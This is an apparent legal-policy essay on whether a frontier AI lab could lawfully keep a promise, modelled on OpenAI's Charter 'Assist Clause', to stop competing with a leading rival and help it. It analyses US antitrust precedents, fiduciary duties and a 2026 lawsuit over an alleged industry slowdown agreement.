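# Could a frontier AI lab legally keep a promise to stand down and assist a leading rival?

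## What would the lab be promising, and which laws apply?

Frontier AI labs are the few companies that build the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They compete for customers, staff and computing power, and several are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2018 OpenAI, then a nonprofit, published a one-page Charter of principles for pursuing AGI. It included an unusual promise that if a responsible project came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and help it instead.

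A stand-down promise could conflict with both competition law and company law. Competition law in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom exists in large part to keep rivals from agreeing not to compete. Under company law, directors are expected to look after the business, which normally rules out handing it to a competitor. Whether a lab could legally keep its promise still depends largely on what exactly it promised and how it keeps the promise.

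### The Assist Clause

The stand-down promise in OpenAI's Charter, the Assist Clause, is two sentences in a passage on long-term safety. Its beneficiary is any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project". OpenAI defines neither adjective, and "project" could cover a government programme or a foreign company as well as a local competitor. OpenAI also doesn't say who would judge whether a project is value-aligned, though presumably it meant to do so itself.

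The trigger is that the project "comes close to building AGI before we do". OpenAI gives one illustration, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", and hedges even that, since this is only what a typical condition "might be". (Whether those words are definite enough for a court to apply, and whether some lab already meets them, are matters for contract law.)

Once the condition is met, OpenAI commits to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A company can stop competing on its own, and companies often leave markets, but it cannot give a rival anything private unless the rival agrees to take it. OpenAI left the details to "case-by-case agreements", which may be the most important words in the clause legally, because competition law's strictest rules apply to agreements between rivals.

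OpenAI's stated reason for the clause was its fear that the last stage of AGI development would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". When two labs are nearly level, each has a reason to cut its safety testing short, since any delay may give the other the lead. If the lab in second place withdraws, the leader can spend longer on testing without losing its lead to that rival. The clause also fits OpenAI's mission as described in the Charter, which OpenAI would consider fulfilled if its work helped others build safe and beneficial AGI. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a later statement of OpenAI's strategy, lists the clause and a cap on investors' returns as parts of a structure meant to give the company the right incentives.

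Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic, seems to have been the clause's chief advocate. Tech Brew, summarising a *New Yorker* investigation, describes notes in which Amodei argued for a "merge and assist" clause, under which OpenAI would donate its resources to the safer rival. Microsoft's 2019 investment soon threatened the clause. Amodei ranked preserving it first among his safety demands, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed to that demand, according to a passage of the *New Yorker* article quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #16*. As the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," Amodei recalled. Altman denied that the provision existed until Amodei read it aloud, according to the same passage.

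This account comes largely from a man who now leads a competing company, so it deserves some caution. If it is right, it shows a weakness in promises of this kind. Even if the Charter stayed unchanged, OpenAI could sign a private contract with an investor that removed its power to carry out the most far-reaching form of assistance.

### Whether the clause still stands

Altman's *Our principles* (2026), published on 26 April, sets out five principles for OpenAI's work: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. None of them contains a stand-down promise. A day later Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project.

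That is wrong as a description of the Charter's text. Altman neither mentioned the Charter nor repealed it. The clause is worded identically in a copy from 8 April 2026, before the new principles, and a copy from 24 June, after them. The first is in AGORA, an online collection of AI governance documents, and the second is of OpenAI's own page. Not For Private Gain's *Sept 2026 update* (2026), by a group of legal advocates who monitor the company's restructuring, records that the Charter was still on OpenAI's website that month with the clause in it. OpenAI also has a reason to keep the Charter there, since it agreed in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) that its for-profit company would publish it.

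It is much less clear whether OpenAI would act on the clause. Not For Private Gain notes that the company has given little public indication of how it regards the commitment, and insiders told the *New Yorker* that the Charter no longer guides its behaviour, according to Tech Brew. The closest statement in the new principles is that Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before it goes further, which it could do while still competing with them.

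The new principles also supply an argument against standing down. Altman's first principle is to resist the concentration of power in a few hands, and a lab that gives its resources to the leading lab adds to that concentration. The 2018 Charter has the same tension, since in it OpenAI promises to avoid uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power". In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, credit commercial competition with helping to prevent a concentration of power. People who believe this have a reason of principle, as well as a financial one, to keep competing.

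However, Altman promised to be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change", and OpenAI announced no change to the Assist Clause in its new principles. The fairest reading is probably that the clause stands as a published commitment, but that OpenAI declines to explain what it now means. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm the commitment in the first annual report on its mission, and to describe any preparations for carrying it out. OpenAI had not published that report by September 2026.

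In 2018, OpenAI was a nonprofit with no stockholders. It took on investors with capped returns in 2019, and in October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a kind of for-profit company with a stated public purpose. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, everyone with equity in that company now holds the same traditional stock, which grows in value as the company succeeds. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints the company's directors, and Not For Private Gain put the value of the foundation's stake at close to $200 billion. The foundation has the best claim to insist that OpenAI follow the clause, but it would lose an enormous sum if OpenAI did.

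### Lab A, Lab B and three others

OpenAI's history complicates the legal questions, which are easier to see in a simpler case. Suppose that five labs compete at the frontier. Some years ago, Lab B published a stand-down promise with the wording of the Assist Clause. Lab A now leads, and Labs C, D and E, which promised nothing, are close behind. All five sell access to their models in the United States, the EU and the UK. Lab B, like OpenAI, is a Delaware public benefit corporation with outside investors.

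Lab B's withdrawal would end a two-lab race, but here Labs C, D and E would still be pursuing Lab A. Lab A may therefore gain little time unless Lab B's help also widens Lab A's lead. But the more that help widens the lead, the more reason the other three labs, their customers and the competition authorities have to object.

The promise has four stages, and the law may treat each differently. The first is publication, when Lab B puts the promise on its website. Nobody has signed anything, and customers can still buy everything they could before. The only legal question at this stage is whether a public statement could itself be an agreement with a rival, or an invitation to make one.

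To trigger the promise, someone at Lab B has to conclude that Lab A will more likely than not build AGI within two years, and that Lab A is careful enough to deserve help. Released models and published test results offer some evidence, but Lab A's unreleased models, research plans and safety tests would offer much more. Lab B's board would be rash to give up a business without asking to see them. But competitors who show each other their plans can get into legal trouble before either has given up anything.

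Lab B then stops competing, which it could do in several ways:

- It could pause the training of new models and go on selling the old ones.
- It could withdraw its products, so that its customers must move to one of the other four labs.
- It could dismiss its researchers, who might join Lab C as easily as Lab A, or reassign them to work that does not compete, such as safety research.

A promise to "stop competing with" Lab A might mean leaving only the race to AGI, or leaving every market in which the two companies sell. The clause's purpose favours the narrower reading, since pausing training relieves the pressure on Lab A, while withdrawing an existing chatbot mostly inconveniences its users. The purpose does not quite settle the question, because Lab A may also hurry its next release if it fears losing subscribers. Still, the narrower reading does less harm to present customers and leaves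 Lab B with revenue, so its lawyers would surely prefer it.

The last moment is assistance. The mildest form is safety research, particularly if Lab B publishes it for all four rivals to use. Lab B could also lease or give Lab A its compute, meaning the data centres and specialised chips on which labs train and run models. It could hand over its weights, the numbers a model acquires in training, which let anyone with enough hardware run a copy. It could send Lab A its staff, or the two companies could merge, as Amodei's "merge and assist" envisaged. These acts also differ in how easily Lab B could reverse them. Lab B could resume a paused training run next month if Lab A turned out to be reckless or stuck, but it could not retrieve weights that Lab A had copied, and it would struggle to reassemble a research team that had moved.

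### The legal concepts

In the United States, the main rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an 1890 federal statute that prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts read this as prohibiting only agreements that restrain competition unreasonably. An agreement requires at least two independent parties, so Lab B cannot break Section 1 alone. AI labs already face antitrust risk. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports a suit filed that September, which accuses the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers. EU and UK law contain similar prohibitions, with their own tests.

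US courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing how much an agreement harms competition against how much it helps it. They apply the per se rule to a few kinds of agreement between competitors, such as those to fix prices or divide up customers, and condemn these without examining their effects or motives. Lab B's motive is the strongest point in its promise's favor, so a great deal depends on which test a court would choose.

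Merger control covers deals that combine businesses. In the US, Section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition, and the parties to large deals must notify the authorities and wait before completing them. The EU and the UK have their own merger rules. Merger control can apply to purchases of assets as well as shares, so Labs A and B might need clearance even if they remained separate companies.

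Fiduciary duty governs the people who would decide whether to stand down. The directors of a Delaware company owe the company and its stockholders a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves properly before they act, and a duty of loyalty, which requires them to put the company's interests above their own. OpenAI wrote in its Charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", but this expresses a value rather than the duties that Delaware law ordinarily places on directors of a for-profit company.

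A public benefit corporation (PBC) comes somewhat closer to the Charter's language. Its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public purpose stated in its certificate of incorporation. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity" (quoted in Lévesque 2026, *Public Good or Private Gain?*). Directors with a purpose like that have more room to help a rival than the directors of an ordinary company, but their duty to balance these interests does not let them ignore any one of them.

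Contract law determines whether a promise is legally binding. Under US law, a contract generally requires an offer, an acceptance and consideration, meaning that each side gives or promises something in exchange. The terms must also be definite enough for a court to enforce. A company that publicly announces its good intentions usually has not formed a contract, although courts sometimes protect a person who reasonably relied on a promise and was harmed as a result.

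### Permission and compulsion

The Assist Clause raises two legal questions that people often confuse: whether Lab B may keep its promise, and whether anyone can compel it to. Competition law, merger control and directors' duties bear mainly on the first. Contract law bears mainly on the second, as do the powers that stockholders and public officials have over a company with a stated mission. The answers can easily differ. Lab B might be free to pause its training while nobody has the right to insist on it, in which case the promise is only a policy, which a later board can abandon when keeping it becomes burdensome. Or Lab B might sign a detailed contract with Lab A that no court will enforce because it is an unlawful restraint of trade.

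Making the promise more credible by making it enforceable would also make it easier to challenge under antitrust law. Lab B's lawyers would want Lab A's signature, precise terms and something in return. But a signed, precise deal in which one leading competitor agrees to stop competing with another is close to the best evidence an antitrust plaintiff could find.

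## Does publishing the promise count as an agreement under US law?

If Lab B publishes its promise and no rival responds, the promise is almost certainly not an agreement under US law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers only a "contract", "combination" or "conspiracy", and Labs A, C, D and E may have done nothing except read the promise.

However, US courts sometimes infer an agreement from what rivals do after one of them announces a plan, even if the rivals signed nothing and never spoke. In September 2026, four subscribers asked a federal court in California to find an illegal agreement among AI companies, based mostly on their leaders' public statements. Lab B's lawyers therefore need to know how much it can announce about competing less before a court could treat the announcement as one side of an agreement.

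### What a company may announce on its own

In *Copperweld v. Independence Tube* (1984), the Supreme Court explained why Section 1 does not cover a company acting alone. When independent companies make decisions together, the market loses some of the separate decision-makers that competition depends on. A company that decides for itself causes no such loss, and it would probably compete less aggressively if judges reviewed all its decisions for reasonableness. A company acting alone can therefore cut its output or leave a market without breaking Section 1, even if its customers suffer.

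It can also say in advance that it will do so. In *United States v. Colgate* (1919), the soap maker Colgate had told dealers what prices to charge and refused to supply those who charged less. The Supreme Court read the indictment as alleging no agreement with the dealers, and held that a manufacturer may choose its customers and announce beforehand when it will refuse to sell. Lab B's promise has much the same form, since Lab B announces what it will do if a stated condition is met.

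The comparison is imperfect because Colgate was addressing its dealers, and a company that addresses its rivals invites more suspicion. The Court also left open the case of a company that acts to create or maintain a monopoly. Lab B isn't seeking a monopoly for itself, but it might help Lab A acquire one.

Under *Monsanto v. Spray-Rite* (1984), a plaintiff must prove more than the announcement. Spray-Rite, a discount distributor of herbicides, lost its supply from Monsanto after other distributors complained about its prices. The Court held that complaints followed by a termination do not prove an agreement, because a manufacturer can listen to complaints and still decide independently. The plaintiff needs evidence that tends to rule out independent action and points to "a conscious commitment to a common scheme". The Court added in a footnote that a plaintiff in a case like Spray-Rite's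 needs evidence that the manufacturer sought a distributor's agreement and that the distributor communicated it. Spray-Rite still won, because the jury had heard that Monsanto pressed another distributor to charge its suggested prices and that the distributor told Monsanto it would.

Many antitrust suits fail before reaching a jury, under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007). Telephone and internet subscribers alleged that the regional phone companies had agreed to stay out of one another's territories. Their main evidence was that none had tried to enter. The Court ruled that parallel behaviour is not enough, even when each company is watching the others, because each may have its own reasons for it. A complaint must contain facts that make an agreement plausible, or the judge will dismiss it before the plaintiffs can demand internal documents.

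The subscribers in *Twombly* also cited a public remark by one company's chief executive, who said that entering a neighbour's territory might earn a quick dollar but would not be right. A frontier lab's leader could easily say something similar about racing a careful rival. The complaint still failed, partly because the executive had also given business reasons for staying out.

### How a public plan becomes a shared one

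*Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939) is the precedent that should worry Lab B's lawyers most. The manager of a Texas cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors and named all eight at the top of the letter, so each knew the others had received it. He wanted them to make cheaper cinemas charge at least 25 cents for films after their first run, and to bar those cinemas from showing the films in double bills. The distributors largely complied, though nobody produced direct evidence that they had discussed it with one another.

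The Court still found a conspiracy. It was enough that the distributors knew the plan called for joint action and went along with it. The Court also considered their incentives, since a distributor that complied alone risked losing business to the other seven, while all eight could profit if they complied together. Each had therefore probably counted on the others to comply.

A stand-down promise differs from that letter because the Assist Clause doesn't provide for the leading lab to raise its prices, slow its research or turn customers away. If Lab B withdraws and Lab A carries on building and selling models as it would have done anyway, a court would struggle to find that Lab A had joined a plan. That would change if Lab B's announcement included a request for something in return, such as a commitment by Lab A to delay its next model, and Lab A then delayed it.

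### Invitations that nobody accepts

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares federal antitrust enforcement with the Department of Justice, can sometimes act before a rival responds. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair methods of competition", and the FTC has long treated an invitation to collude as one of them, even if the recipient ignores it.

Two of the FTC's cases involved statements to investors. Valassis and News America Marketing were the only two publishers of the coupon booklets inserted in US newspapers. On a call with stock analysts in 2004, Valassis's chief executive said the company would settle for its existing market share and quote News America's customers a price well above the going rate. He said Valassis would go back to cutting prices if News America kept pursuing its customers. The FTC accepted that companies have good reasons to brief investors, but it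 concluded in 2006 that this much detail was meant for News America.

In *U-Haul* (2010), the FTC alleged that the truck-rental company's chief executive had told managers to raise rates and let its competitor Budget know. He then used an earnings call to signal that U-Haul would hold its higher rates for a while to see whether Budget followed. U-Haul and Valassis both settled, so no court ruled on the FTC's theory in either case. Section 5 also carries milder penalties than the Sherman Act. The FTC can order a company to stop, but customers cannot sue for damages.

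Lab B's promise looks unlike these invitations in most respects. It contains no price or threat of retaliation, and it has an obvious purpose besides influencing a rival, which is to tell staff, donors and the public what kind of organisation Lab B means to be. But with the phrase "case-by-case agreements", OpenAI told any qualifying rival that it expected to negotiate the terms on which it would stop competing. An FTC lawyer could reasonably call that an invitation. However, the clause is so vague about who qualifies, and when, that a rival could hardly act on it without further talks, and those talks would be much easier to challenge than the website.

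### Felstead's reading of the Assist Clause

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, applies this law separately to the two parts of the Assist Clause. If OpenAI had promised only to stop competing, keeping the promise might be purely unilateral. The withdrawal could reduce output as much as a cartel would, but it would lack the agreement that Section 1 requires. However, OpenAI also promised to start assisting the other project, which would presumably have to consent. Once OpenAI acted on the clause, a court might see an agreement between competitors to limit output.

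Felstead reasons the same way about coordinated pausing, a scheme Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023 in which labs would pause work when a model showed dangerous capabilities. A lab that pauses voluntarily, perhaps under public pressure, raises little antitrust concern as long as it has no express or implied understanding with the others. A contract between labs to pause carries considerable risk. Felstead describes the Assist Clause as a form of voluntary pausing, which is slightly generous, since Alaga and Schuett's voluntary version contains no commitments at all. But Section 1 covers commitments between competitors, and OpenAI made this one to the public.

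The distinction between stopping and assisting is useful but imperfect, because some assistance needs no agreement and stopping can easily become part of one. Lab B could publish its safety research, or even its model weights, and Lab A could use them without contacting Lab B. Releasing the weights would fit the clause's purpose badly, though, because it would also help other labs and anyone who wanted to misuse them. If Lab B waits to withdraw until Lab A has agreed to take its researchers and pay for its data centres, a court is unlikely to treat the withdrawal as a separate decision.

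In a criminal Sherman Act case, the agreement itself is the offence, and the government need not prove that anyone carried it out, according to the Department of Justice's manual for prosecutors, which Felstead quotes. If Labs A and B agreed today that Lab B would leave when AGI was two years away, they could not defend themselves by arguing that AGI was still more than two years away.

### One promise, matching promises and private notice

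Lab B has a strong case that a single published promise is not an agreement. When OpenAI wrote its clause in 2018, it sold no commercial product, and Anthropic, now one of its main rivals, was not founded until 2021, so the two could not have agreed on the clause then. A rival's later silence shouldn't change this, because companies have no duty to denounce what their competitors publish.

Suppose instead that Labs C, D and E publish the same promise within a month of Lab B. Each could have its own reasons. Safety-minded researchers may prefer to work for a lab that makes the promise, and a lab that doesn't might look reckless by comparison. *Twombly* protects this kind of imitation. So does *In re Musical Instruments* (2015), in which the federal appeals court for California and other western states upheld the dismissal of a suit against guitar makers. The makers had adopted similar policies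 against advertising low prices, allegedly under pressure from a large retailer, but each had reason to yield to that retailer whatever the others did.

Matching promises are legally risky when each makes sense only if the others are made too. A lab that promises to drop out of a race gives up a possible fortune, and it would do so more readily if it knew that its rivals would drop out for it. If each promise took effect only once the others had made theirs, a court could infer an agreement, as in *Interstate Circuit*. Identical wording or a shared draft would make that inference easier. Several labs belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that runs a voluntary information-sharing arrangement, and they could share a draft there. Minutes showing that members settled the text at the Forum could be strong evidence of an agreement, though membership alone proves little.

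An intermediary would not solve the problem. Alaga and Schuett suggest that each lab could sign a contract with the same auditor and promise to pause when the auditor reports that any lab's model has failed its tests. The labs would have no contract with one another, but Felstead warns that this arrangement may still work like a coordinated limit on output, because one lab's failed test would stop its competitors' work.

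The legal risk is greatest when Lab B tells Lab A privately when and how it will stop. A one-way message is not yet an agreement. But customers and investors also need to know that Lab B is leaving, and a public notice would serve every ordinary business purpose, so a court would question why Lab B sent a private one. Lab A could use the advance warning to raise its prices or relax its release schedule before anyone else knew that it had one fewer competitor. A plaintiff could then point to an invitation and to conduct consistent with accepting it. If Lab A wrote back to ask for a different date, the plaintiff would have little need to infer an agreement.

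The trigger creates a similar difficulty. If Lab B concludes from public evidence that Lab A is within two years of AGI, the decision is its own. But if Lab A supplies the estimate in confidence, it has helped prompt its rival to withdraw. Lab B can best preserve its independence by relying on public evidence and announcing its withdrawal to everyone at once, though it would then be giving up a business on much poorer information than Lab A could have provided.

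### Buist v. Anthropic

The first major test of these rules on frontier labs began on 18 September 2026, when four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the Northern District of California (No. 3:26-cv-10693; Hetzscholdt 2026, *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues*). The plaintiffs come from Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, and hope to represent paying subscribers nationwide.

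Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, describes the plaintiffs' central claim that the four companies agreed to slow improvements to their competing products, in breach of Section 1. The plaintiffs want a jury trial, an injunction and treble damages (three times the loss they prove). They argue that subscribers are harmed because they get less for their money if the product improves more slowly than it would have under competition.

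Most of their evidence comes from a single week. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argued that labs must improve their models' capabilities more slowly, and proposed three steps. The first, and the only step Anthropic committed itself to, was to give outside evaluators ongoing access to each lab, much like that of employees. In the second, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". The third was coordination between governments, including authoritarian ones. Amodei wrote that some of the second step's coordination was "legally challenging" and would need government support, including a narrow antitrust waiver.

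Amodei published the essay on 12 September. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably the same day, the Associated Press reported. On 14 September, by Stan's account, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation. On 15 September, Chris Lehane, who heads policy at OpenAI, said that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for some weeks.

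The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the public response, which Altman joined, as the acceptance. In their words, the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Stan notes that they cite no internal documents or confidential witnesses. They present Amodei's call for a waiver as evidence that he knew coordination was legally risky, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as evidence of intent.

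The plaintiffs also cite a July 2026 statement, signed by senior employees of several labs, that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The signatories were asking governments to support a global slowdown, and US antitrust law generally protects companies that jointly petition the government. Still, the acknowledgment helps the plaintiffs because it suggests that no lab would gain by slowing alone. A slowdown by all four would then look more like the conduct of the distributors in *Interstate Circuit*.

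The plaintiffs oppose a private agreement to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". According to the Associated Press, they don't object to a company that slows down by itself for safety's sake, or to companies that ask Congress for regulation or an exemption. Even on their view of the law, Lab B could decide by itself to stop training immediately.

The plaintiffs have better evidence that the companies communicated than that they agreed on anything specific. Four leaders' replies to one another and weeks of acknowledged joint work go beyond the parallel conduct in *Twombly*. Communicating in public doesn't protect the companies either. In a 1990 decision on petroleum prices, the appeals court that would review this case held that a jury could infer collusion partly from oil companies' public price announcements, which seemed to serve mainly to inform competitors.

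But people can agree that AI is moving too fast without agreeing to slow it, and the public statements contain no shared speed limit, date or threshold. Amodei made the legally difficult kinds of coordination depend on government support, so his essay reads more like a request for permission than an offer a rival could accept immediately. Altman's answer is also ambiguous, because he said OpenAI need not wait to begin "the work of providing this confidence", which could mean safety testing with no limit on anyone's progress. The plaintiffs must also show harm to themselves. Damages are hard to prove because they sued six days after the essay appeared, but for an injunction they can show a threatened loss instead.

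The companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment when the suit became public. The press appears to have reported no formal answer, motion or ruling by early December, though court filings often go unreported. Defendants in such cases usually begin with a motion to dismiss under *Twombly*, and their best argument would be that discussing something is not the same as agreeing to it.

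### Public signals since the lawsuit

The lab leaders have kept talking in public. On 30 November, in *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that a lab show its safeguards are adequate before passing each one. The limits would change over time. They suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a yardstick.

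Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate. He also argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and that labs could easily game it.

This exchange comes closer to the language of agreement than anything in the Assist Clause, because OpenAI was asking competitors to adopt a common limit, but it falls well short of showing that they did. Kaplan disputed the measure the limits would depend on, and in a contract negotiation his reply would look more like a counter-offer than an acceptance. A plaintiff would probably cite the exchange anyway, along with Anthropic's disclosure of technical figures about its models to its rivals and everyone else. The companies could answer that they were debating public policy in the open. That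 defense would be weaker if they later settled on a number in private and began to follow it.

### A promise older than any response

The plaintiffs' theory in *Buist* could apply to a promise like OpenAI's even though OpenAI published it in 2018. An offer still on a company's website is arguably still open, and under *Interstate Circuit* a rival can join a plan it had no part in writing. Suppose Lab A's chief executive posts that Lab A welcomes Lab B's commitment and looks forward to working out the details. Under the plaintiffs' theory, that post could be the acceptance, and the agreement would date from the post rather than from the promise.

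A court should find this less convincing than the claim in *Buist* itself. There, the rivals answered within a day and allegedly took on the same burden. A friendly remark about a clause several years old is weak evidence of a common scheme, particularly if Lab A changes nothing about its own business. The remark would matter much more if it opened negotiations. (EU law has a looser concept, the concerted practice, which may catch some contacts that fall short of an agreement.)

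The promise's age may even help Lab B. If Lab B withdraws, it can argue, as Colgate did, that it is only doing what it announced, under a policy it adopted for its own reasons long before Lab A had anything to offer. That argument works only if the withdrawal matches the announcement. But the Assist Clause is worded so loosely that almost any withdrawal would match it, including one whose real terms Labs A and B had settled between themselves beforehand. A judge would therefore learn little from the match, and would probably want to check the labs' emails for evidence of an agreement.

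## Could US rivals lawfully agree that one stands down and helps?

Suppose Lab B keeps its promise by signing an agreement with Lab A to stop training frontier models and give Lab A some of what it has built. Nobody could dispute that an agreement exists, so the legal question would be whether it unreasonably restrains competition. A judge would first choose between the rule of reason and the per se rule. Under the per se rule, the court would not consider Lab B's evidence that it was trying to prevent a catastrophe.

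### The bar-review precedent

The closest Supreme Court precedent is *Palmer v. BRG of Georgia* (1990), which concerned a deal between Harcourt Brace Jovanovich (HBJ), the country's largest provider of bar-review courses for law graduates, and BRG, a Georgia company. HBJ entered Georgia in 1976, and the two competed directly, often intensely, from 1977 to 1979. In early 1980, HBJ gave BRG an exclusive licence to use its materials and its "Bar/Bri" name in Georgia, and promised not to compete there. BRG promised to stay out of the other states where HBJ operated.

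BRG agreed to pay HBJ $100 for each student it enrolled and 40% of revenue over $350. It immediately raised the price of its course from $150 to more than $400. If the $350 threshold applied per student, HBJ would collect $120 of a student's $400 fee without teaching anyone, and BRG would keep $280, nearly double its old price.

Two lower courts found nothing unlawful, because the companies had not agreed on a price and had not split up a market in which both had competed, since BRG got all of Georgia. The Supreme Court reversed in a short unsigned opinion and called the agreement "unlawful on its face". It inferred the purpose of raising prices from the revenue formula and the immediate price rise. It also held that competitors may not allocate markets between themselves, whether or not they divide one they used to share. For the second point it relied on *United States v. Topco Associates*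 (1972), where it had applied the per se rule to supermarket chains' exclusive territories even though the trial judge had found that the territories helped the chains compete with larger ones.

A stand-down agreement is structured much like the deal in Georgia, where one leading competitor left the market and the other received its product. HBJ's licence was valuable assistance, but it did not make the agreement lawful. Lab B would therefore need a stronger defence than having handed over its model weights.

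The Assist Clause differs from the agreement between BRG and HBJ, though. It contains no payment to the lab that withdraws, and the leading lab gives up no territory in return. BRG and HBJ were also the two main providers in Georgia, whereas Labs C, D and E would still compete with Lab A. These differences could matter a lot under the rule of reason, but very little under the per se rule.

Lab B might also argue that it is leaving a race to invent AGI, which has no customers yet to overcharge. This argument is strongest if Lab B keeps selling its existing models. But its next model would have competed with Lab A's next model whether or not either was AGI, and customers would lose the choice between them.

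### Why safety is a weak defence

Lab B's obvious defence is that the race is dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade its 69,000 members to bid against one another on price, so clients had to choose an engineer by background and reputation before discussing a fee. The society argued that price competition would produce inferior engineering and endanger the public. The trial judge declined to make findings on whether it would, and the society wanted the courts to examine the question.

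The Supreme Court held that they didn't need to. It called the society's defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Even under the rule of reason, a court asks whether an agreement promotes competition or suppresses it, so a defendant cannot justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful. The Court made no exception for engineers, even though their projects affect public safety.

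OpenAI's reason for the Assist Clause, its fear of a rushed race, is the same sort of claim. This is awkward for Lab B, because better evidence that competition makes labs skimp on testing also makes it clearer that the lab is arguing that competition is unreasonable.

AGI might be far more dangerous than a badly designed building. That difference matters a great deal morally, but it is a weak legal argument because the Court never asked how great the danger was in the engineers' case. The Court upheld its rule in *National Collegiate Athletic Association v. Alston* (2021), where the NCAA, which governs US college sports, asked for more lenient treatment because its members serve an educational purpose. The Court unanimously refused and said that anyone seeking an exemption for a special industry should ask Congress.

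The engineers' case leaves some room for safety cooperation. The Court accepted that ethical norms can promote competition, and it allowed the society to seek permission for a narrower rule against deceptively low bids. Labs could defend a common safety test on similar grounds, since customers who cannot assess models themselves could use the results to compare them. The society's later account, *Engineering Ethics and Antitrust Law* (2025), similarly concludes that professions should pursue safety through standards and qualifications. But this reasoning would not justify an agreement for Lab B to stand down, because that would remove one of the options customers are comparing.

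Lower courts have occasionally been more receptive to social benefits. In *United States v. Brown University* (1993), a federal appeals court considered an agreement among elite universities to give financial aid only according to need. It sent the case back so that the trial judge could weigh the claim that the agreement opened the universities to more poor students. Lab B could cite the decision, but wider access to a university is easier to describe as a benefit to consumers than a lower risk of catastrophe is, because most of the benefit of the lower risk would go to people who buy nothing from either lab. *Alston* has also made the decision a less reliable guide.

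Experts disagree about how far the engineers' case reaches. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collects antitrust specialists' views on AI companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. One specialist thinks the case arguably prevents courts from weighing safety benefits against lost competition. Another thinks the ordinary rule of reason can accommodate legitimate cooperation, but warns that industries have a long history of adopting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The two views are easy to reconcile for joint testing but much harder to reconcile for an agreement to stop building models.

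### The carmakers who agreed to go slowly

In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. Federal officials had encouraged carmakers in the 1960s to work together on devices that would reduce exhaust fumes, but the department alleged that they had instead cooperated since as early as 1953 in "hindering and delaying" such devices, according to Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy*.

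A grand jury investigated the companies for eighteen months without indicting anyone. The government then brought a civil case, alleging that the companies had conspired to eliminate competition in researching, developing, making and installing pollution controls, and in buying patents from outsiders. It settled the case after eight months of negotiation. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California recounted this history when it approved the settlement in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n*, and the Supreme Court affirmed in 1970.

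The decree of October 1969 barred the carmakers from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators, according to a summary of *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1981). The court's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) kept a ban on combining to restrain the development of emission-control devices or to delay their installation, but expressly allowed otherwise lawful joint research. The carmakers could therefore work on a device together, but each had to decide for itself when to install it.

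The decree is weaker authority than *Palmer* because the companies admitted nothing and no court ruled on whether they broke the law. The carmakers also allegedly held back a remedy, while Lab B would be holding back a product it considers dangerous. But the government treated an agreement to slow research as a restraint of trade without alleging that anyone fixed car prices. The government also sued despite its earlier encouragement, so the labs should be careful about relying on a friendly official's approval.

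The agreement could also slow work on a remedy along with the danger. Lab B presumably has its own methods for making models safe, and safety research will slow if it closes its training programme and nobody else pursues those methods.

### A joint project with the halt inside it

Lab B has a better chance if the halt is a limited term in a joint project that produces something new, because the halt might then qualify as an ancillary restraint. The standard example is *Polk Bros. v. Forest City Enterprises*, a 1985 appeals court decision. An appliance retailer and a home-improvement retailer had agreed to share a new building near Chicago, and each promised not to sell the other's main products. A trial judge condemned the promises as a division of the market, but the appeals court disagreed because the building would probably not have existed without them. The appliance retailer would not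 have joined the project if its neighbour could have sold the same goods to shoppers drawn in by the appliance retailer's advertising.

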